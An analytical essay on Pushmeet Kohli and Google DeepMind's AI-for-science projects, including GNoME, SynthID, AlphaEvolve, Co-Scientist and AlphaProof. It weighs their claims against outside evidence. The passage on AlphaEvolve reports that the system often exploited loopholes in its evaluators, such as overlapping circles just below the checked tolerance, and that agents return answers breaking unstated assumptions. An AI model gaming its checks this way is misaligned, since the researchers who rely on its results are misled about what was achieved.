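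Their main objection is to how the calculations arrange atoms. One entry, TbSmSeO2, puts terbium and samarium in separate, regular positions, but the two metals are so alike in size and charge that they would almost certainly mix at random in a real crystal. The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, where this tendency to mix has no effect, but chemists make most such crystals at high temperatures, where it matters a great deal. With the two metals mixed, TbSmSeO2 has the same structure as a compound chemists already knew. Cheetham and Seshadri found this problem throughout the database.

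They then picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about 74% of the entries had known structures, the chance of all ten matching would be below 5%. The matches cast doubt on Merchant and colleagues' claim to have found 45,500 new structural types, since artificial ordering could make an old structure look new. A compound with a known structure can still be valuable, because chemists often find new compounds by putting different elements into an old structure.

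Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that a compound becomes a material only when it shows some useful property, and none of the entries had yet shown one. GNoME's proposed lithium conductors for batteries mostly contain elements that would tend to break down in use. But the two chemists thought the basic approach was sound because the proposed compositions were believable, and they expected the list to include some truly new compounds. Merchant and colleagues had themselves named disorder and the difficulty of making the crystals as open problems.

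Laboratory results are still few compared with the size of the list. The announcement cited A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that reported making 41 new materials. Berkeley Lab (2023) explained that A-Lab used some of GNoME's calculations alongside data from the Materials Project, so the 41 materials were not successes for GNoME alone. Cheetham and Seshadri note that other chemists had raised a similar objection about atomic ordering to A-Lab's results. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's authors, gives a clearer case in slides reporting that a group led by Miura used GNoME's predictions to guide experiments that made new four-element chlorides. This shows that chemists can use the list, but it covers one small family of compounds. Kohli accepts that the most promising candidates still need laboratory tests, and told Lubroth that DeepMind was building its own automated materials laboratory.

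GNoME, like AlphaFold, had a large search space and plenty of data, but its success was measured differently. CASP's organisers compared AlphaFold's predictions with the structures of real proteins. GNoME's developers mostly checked its predictions against another calculation, which left out much of what determines whether anyone can make a crystal or would have a use for it. A problem can therefore meet all four of Kohli's conditions even if its measure of success misses part of the goal.

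It is also unclear how far GNoME counts as Kohli's project. He writes that "we built" it, but he is not among the paper's six authors. The announcement acknowledges him as one of seven sponsors and does not identify the team's unit. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, was another sponsor, and the search used data from 2021, two years before Google Brain merged with DeepMind. The work may therefore have begun outside Kohli's programme.

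### Cells and the shortage of good data

Kohli told Lubroth that the approach is harder to apply to whole cells. A protein has roughly the same shape whether it is measured in Asia, Europe or Africa, but cells can behave quite differently from one place to another. Large collections of cell data, such as CELLxGENE, are so variable and noisy that it is hard to train models on them. Cell biology also has less good data than the Protein Data Bank provided for AlphaFold.

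Researchers could generate artificial data by simulating cells, but Kohli thinks this is a long way off. Even supercomputers built to simulate a protein's movements over a few milliseconds were not enough to solve protein folding, and a cell is far more complicated. He wants biologists to work out how a model's performance depends on the amount and kind of data it gets, as AI researchers have done for language models. The data would need to cover many types of cell and how they respond when scientists interfere with them.

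Kohli sees this as a reason to spend more time and money, and says he would need a mathematical proof before calling a scientific problem unsolvable, which is a very demanding standard. His second condition, which concerns whether experts expect a solution, is more useful in practice.

### Does AI narrow science?

If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists who use it may crowd into the same subjects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this crowding in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, was accepted by *Nature*. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

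To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a second model to turn each paper into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same conventional one, which suggests their authors took less notice of each other's work.

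Individual scientists seemed to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

When Lubroth asked about the study, Kohli called it "a classic correlation versus causation phenomenon". He said that fields with plenty of data, whose scientists already use computers heavily, take up AI first. Others will follow as they collect data and build ways to measure progress, and in the long run, he said, AI will be "a tide that will lift all boats".

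His argument about careers is a good one. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to take up AI, and they would have done well without it. Hao and colleagues tested this by comparing scientists who started using AI in their third year with scientists who had similar records up to then but never used it.

| AI users compared with non-users | All scientists | Similar early careers, by year ten |
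|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 3.02 times | 1.10 times |
| Citations a year | 4.84 times | 1.24 times |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears. The remainder could be an effect of AI, though the two groups may still have differed in ways their early records did not show.

The study answers part of Kohli's objection about narrowing. Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten groups by how much data they had, and within every group AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers. So the narrowing is not only due to AI users choosing topics with more data. But the researchers estimated the amount of data from how often papers used words such as "data" and "dataset", which is a crude measure. They also acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

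The study also compares AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI. AI papers make up fewer than one in a hundred, so their narrower range does not show that science as a whole has narrowed.

Kohli's prediction that the problem will pass is harder to judge. The trend so far is in the opposite direction, as the correlation between a topic's use of AI and its supply of data rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 between 2015 and 2022, and to 0.43 since. Some of that rise may come from the measure itself, because papers that use AI probably mention datasets more often. On the University of Chicago project page *The Thrill of Surprise*, the researchers predict that scientists will keep refining what they already know unless someone changes their incentives.

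Kohli's rule could add to the narrowing, since it admits only problems that experts already agree are important and leaves out questions nobody has thought to ask. He would presumably answer that solving a root node problem opens up new questions for everyone else. This has some support from Hao and colleagues, who found that the papers citing a typical AI paper ranged 3.46% more widely than those citing a conventional one.

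## A wider remit after Google Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Kohli was then running two teams, which *TIME*'s 2023 profile of him calls "AI for Science" and "Responsible and Reliable AI". The second is the later name of the safety team he had set up soon after arriving in 2017. He would not pick a favourite, but the *TIME* reporter noticed that his eyes lit up when he talked about science.

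His later titles all concern science. An undated biography for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, apparently from before the merger, calls him Head of AI for Science at DeepMind. By May 2026 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences listed him as Vice President of Science and Strategic Initiatives. The author's note to his essay in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus* adds the post of Chief Scientist of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations. Google's blog also lists the Cloud post, but gives no starting date or job description. The job may be related to selling his teams' tools. Quartz (2026) reported that BASF and Klarna were trying out AlphaEvolve, a system for improving programs, and that Bayer Crop Science and US national laboratories were using Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses.

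His Google Research profile lists the unit's fields as biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Some of this work predates the merger, including AlphaCode, which wrote programs for coding contests. SynthID, AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist came later, but neither Google's profiles nor Kohli's essay attributes them to the merger. An indirect link is plausible, since AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist both run on Gemini, the family of language models the merged lab built. The profiles no longer mention the safety team and name no successor, so it is unclear from them whether Kohli handed the team over or the unit absorbed it.

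### The 2026 reshuffle

The lab's leadership changed on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would run the lab and report to Pichai. Their memos put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the app and developer teams. They don't mention Kohli or his unit, so it is unclear from them whom he now reports to.

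Hassabis had backed the science programme from the start, so his giving up daily control could make it harder for the programme to get staff and computing power. But a Google spokesperson said his new role would focus on advancing science and long-term strategy (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Nolan also reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic, as Jumper had, which is more concrete evidence of a loss to the lab's science.

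Jeff Dean also left to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet is a founding investor. Alphabet is therefore now funding outside work close to the unit's own.

### SynthID

SynthID adds a hidden signal to AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can later recognise them. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* with Kohli as last author, describes the text version. Sven Gowal, who led the 2018 work on interval bounds, was also an author.

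A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, often a fragment of a word, and picking one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID changes the random pick. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a new score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

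Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the tournament has a single round between two draws. If "large" has the higher score, it wins whenever at least one draw produces it, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. The four possible scorings are equally likely.

| Score of "big" | Score of "large" | Chance of writing "large" | Chance that the written word scores 1 |
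|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Average | | 40% | 62% |

Averaged over many contexts, "large" appears exactly as often as it would without the watermark. But 62% of the watermarked words score 1, compared with an average of 50% in ordinary text. In 200 watermarked words, a detector with the key would find about 124 ones on average, instead of 100. Chance usually moves that count by about 7, so 124 would be strong evidence of the watermark. In 20 words, it would find an average of 12.4 instead of 10, which is only weak evidence.

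The signal also depends on there being more than one plausible next word. If one word has a probability of 99%, the share of ones rises only to 50.5%, so the watermark is weak in factual answers that allow little variation. Rewriting or translating the text can remove it, and the detector can't identify output from models whose developers never added it.

To test whether the watermark made answers worse, Google added it to some of Gemini's live responses and compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by a few hundredths of one per cent at most, too little to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that users did not notice a loss of quality. The trial did not test how well the watermark survives attempts to remove it.

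### AlphaEvolve

Like RobustFill, AlphaEvolve proposes candidate programs and tests them. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator runs each new version, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. RobustFill only checked whether a candidate matched the user's examples, but AlphaEvolve's numerical scores also reward small improvements, so the search can build on them over thousands of attempts.

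*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a paper Kohli co-wrote, applies the system of the same name to matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers.

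Saving one multiplication matters more on large matrices, because a program can divide them into a 4×4 grid of blocks, divide those blocks again, and save at every level. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. Running time also depends on additions and moving data, so the speedup could be smaller or disappear.

The practical savings came from other programs. One assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve's version recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. A calculation that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for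 only about a twentieth of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

This is why such useful savings need not noticeably speed up AI research as a whole. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. In November, however, Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He may have meant newer models, or help that kept progress going at the same rate as it got harder. The October report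 is better evidence of the size of the effect because it is based on measurements.

### AI Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist works in natural language rather than code. A researcher describes a problem, and a group of Gemini-based agents reads the literature, proposes hypotheses, criticises and ranks them, and repeats the process. Kohli's profiles credit his team with pioneering it, but *A New Era of Discovery* (2026), from Google Research, also describes the underlying work, which *Nature* published in May 2026, as Google Research's own. Kohli calls it "Google's AI co-scientist" in his essay, so it is probably fairest to call it a shared project.

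The best-known test of Co-Scientist came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His group had spent most of a decade working out how a family of genetic elements that helps spread antibiotic resistance gets into different species of bacteria. The elements build their own shells but take tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which species they can enter. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five possible explanations and ranked his group's answer first. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes that answer as unpublished and known only inside Penadés's laboratory at the time.

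*New Scientist* gave a less striking account in 2025. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from viruses, which Co-Scientist had. At the time, the group thought an element could only use tails from a virus in the same cell. The unpublished discovery was that an element could also pick up tails outside the cell, including those of viruses that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

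On this account, Co-Scientist took a short but useful step that experts had missed because of an assumption they had made. The test does not show that it can find an answer whose main parts are missing from the literature. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his group had already done the experiments, and a laboratory without those results would have had five hypotheses to test.

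Gary Peltz of Stanford ran new experiments on existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two of the drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced scarring and helped cells regenerate. With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If two of the five work, dividing them at random would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. A researcher told *New Scientist* that the drugs Co-Scientist suggested were already known to act against scarring.

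*MIT Technology Review* has reported that Google is shifting from specialized scientific tools to agents like this one. The older tools remain useful because agents can call on them. Google's Science Skills bundle, for instance, connects agents to more than 30 databases and tools, including the AlphaFold database. In October 2026, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, presented an agent-based workbench that searches for new antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes) and ranks the candidates in hours.

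### What is left for scientists

Kohli writes that AI is approaching a stage where it "doesn't just facilitate science but begins to do science". He thinks this makes it more important, for now, that people describe their problems well. His collaborators find that when they give an agent a loosely worded problem, it tends to return a solution that breaks an assumption they never wrote down. Kohli calls this a "specification problem". He described the same difficulty to Wiblin in 2019 in the context of testing neural networks, and it now arises when people ask them scientific questions.

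AlphaEvolve has the same difficulty, because its evaluator is its specification. Suppose the task is to fit as many circles as possible into a square, and the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a circle's width. The winning program may then overlap every circle by slightly less than that. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with Javier Gómez-Serrano and others, reported that it often found loopholes of this kind, so writing a sound evaluator took real work. With a sound evaluator, AlphaEvolve can find new results. On more than fifty open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

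Kohli expects later systems to propose hypotheses, design experiments and gather data under human oversight, and to raise questions before anyone thinks to ask them. He thinks scientists will remain because they want meaning as well as answers, and he points out that the telescope did not make astronomers obsolete. The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers choose where to point a telescope, while Kohli expects AI systems to raise questions of their own. He is more persuasive when he warns that scientists who depend on systems they do not understand may accept the answers without enough scrutiny.

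His essay is also too optimistic about testing. He names the speed of testing ideas as one of two obstacles in science, and claims that AI overcomes it by proposing and evaluating hypotheses "at digital speeds". *Conjecture Machines*, from his own lab, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for most fields. Agents have made ideas easy to generate, but cells still need time to grow and reactions time to finish, so "the lab sets the pace". If finding a good hypothesis takes one year and testing it takes three, finding it instantly would shorten the work only from four years to three. Automated laboratories could shorten the testing, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. Kohli concedes much of this for GNoME's crystals.

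His claim holds up best in mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. AlphaProof, another of the unit's systems, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. People had written too few Lean proofs to train it, so the team used Gemini to translate millions of problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from every proof that Lean verified. With a companion system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though it needed days of computation. Lean checks only what the network has written, so the checking does not get harder as networks grow, unlike the proofs about networks that Kohli's earlier team attempted.

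Kohli also wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. He was proved right within the year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. As Kohli expected, a person chose the problem and AI did much of the science. But nobody had to specify the problem anew, since Bernhard Riemann had stated it in 1859. Validation caused no delay either, because Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

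Understanding it takes longer. The first version had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week. Thang Luong, who leads some of Google DeepMind's work on mathematics, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians interpret them and decide what to ask next.
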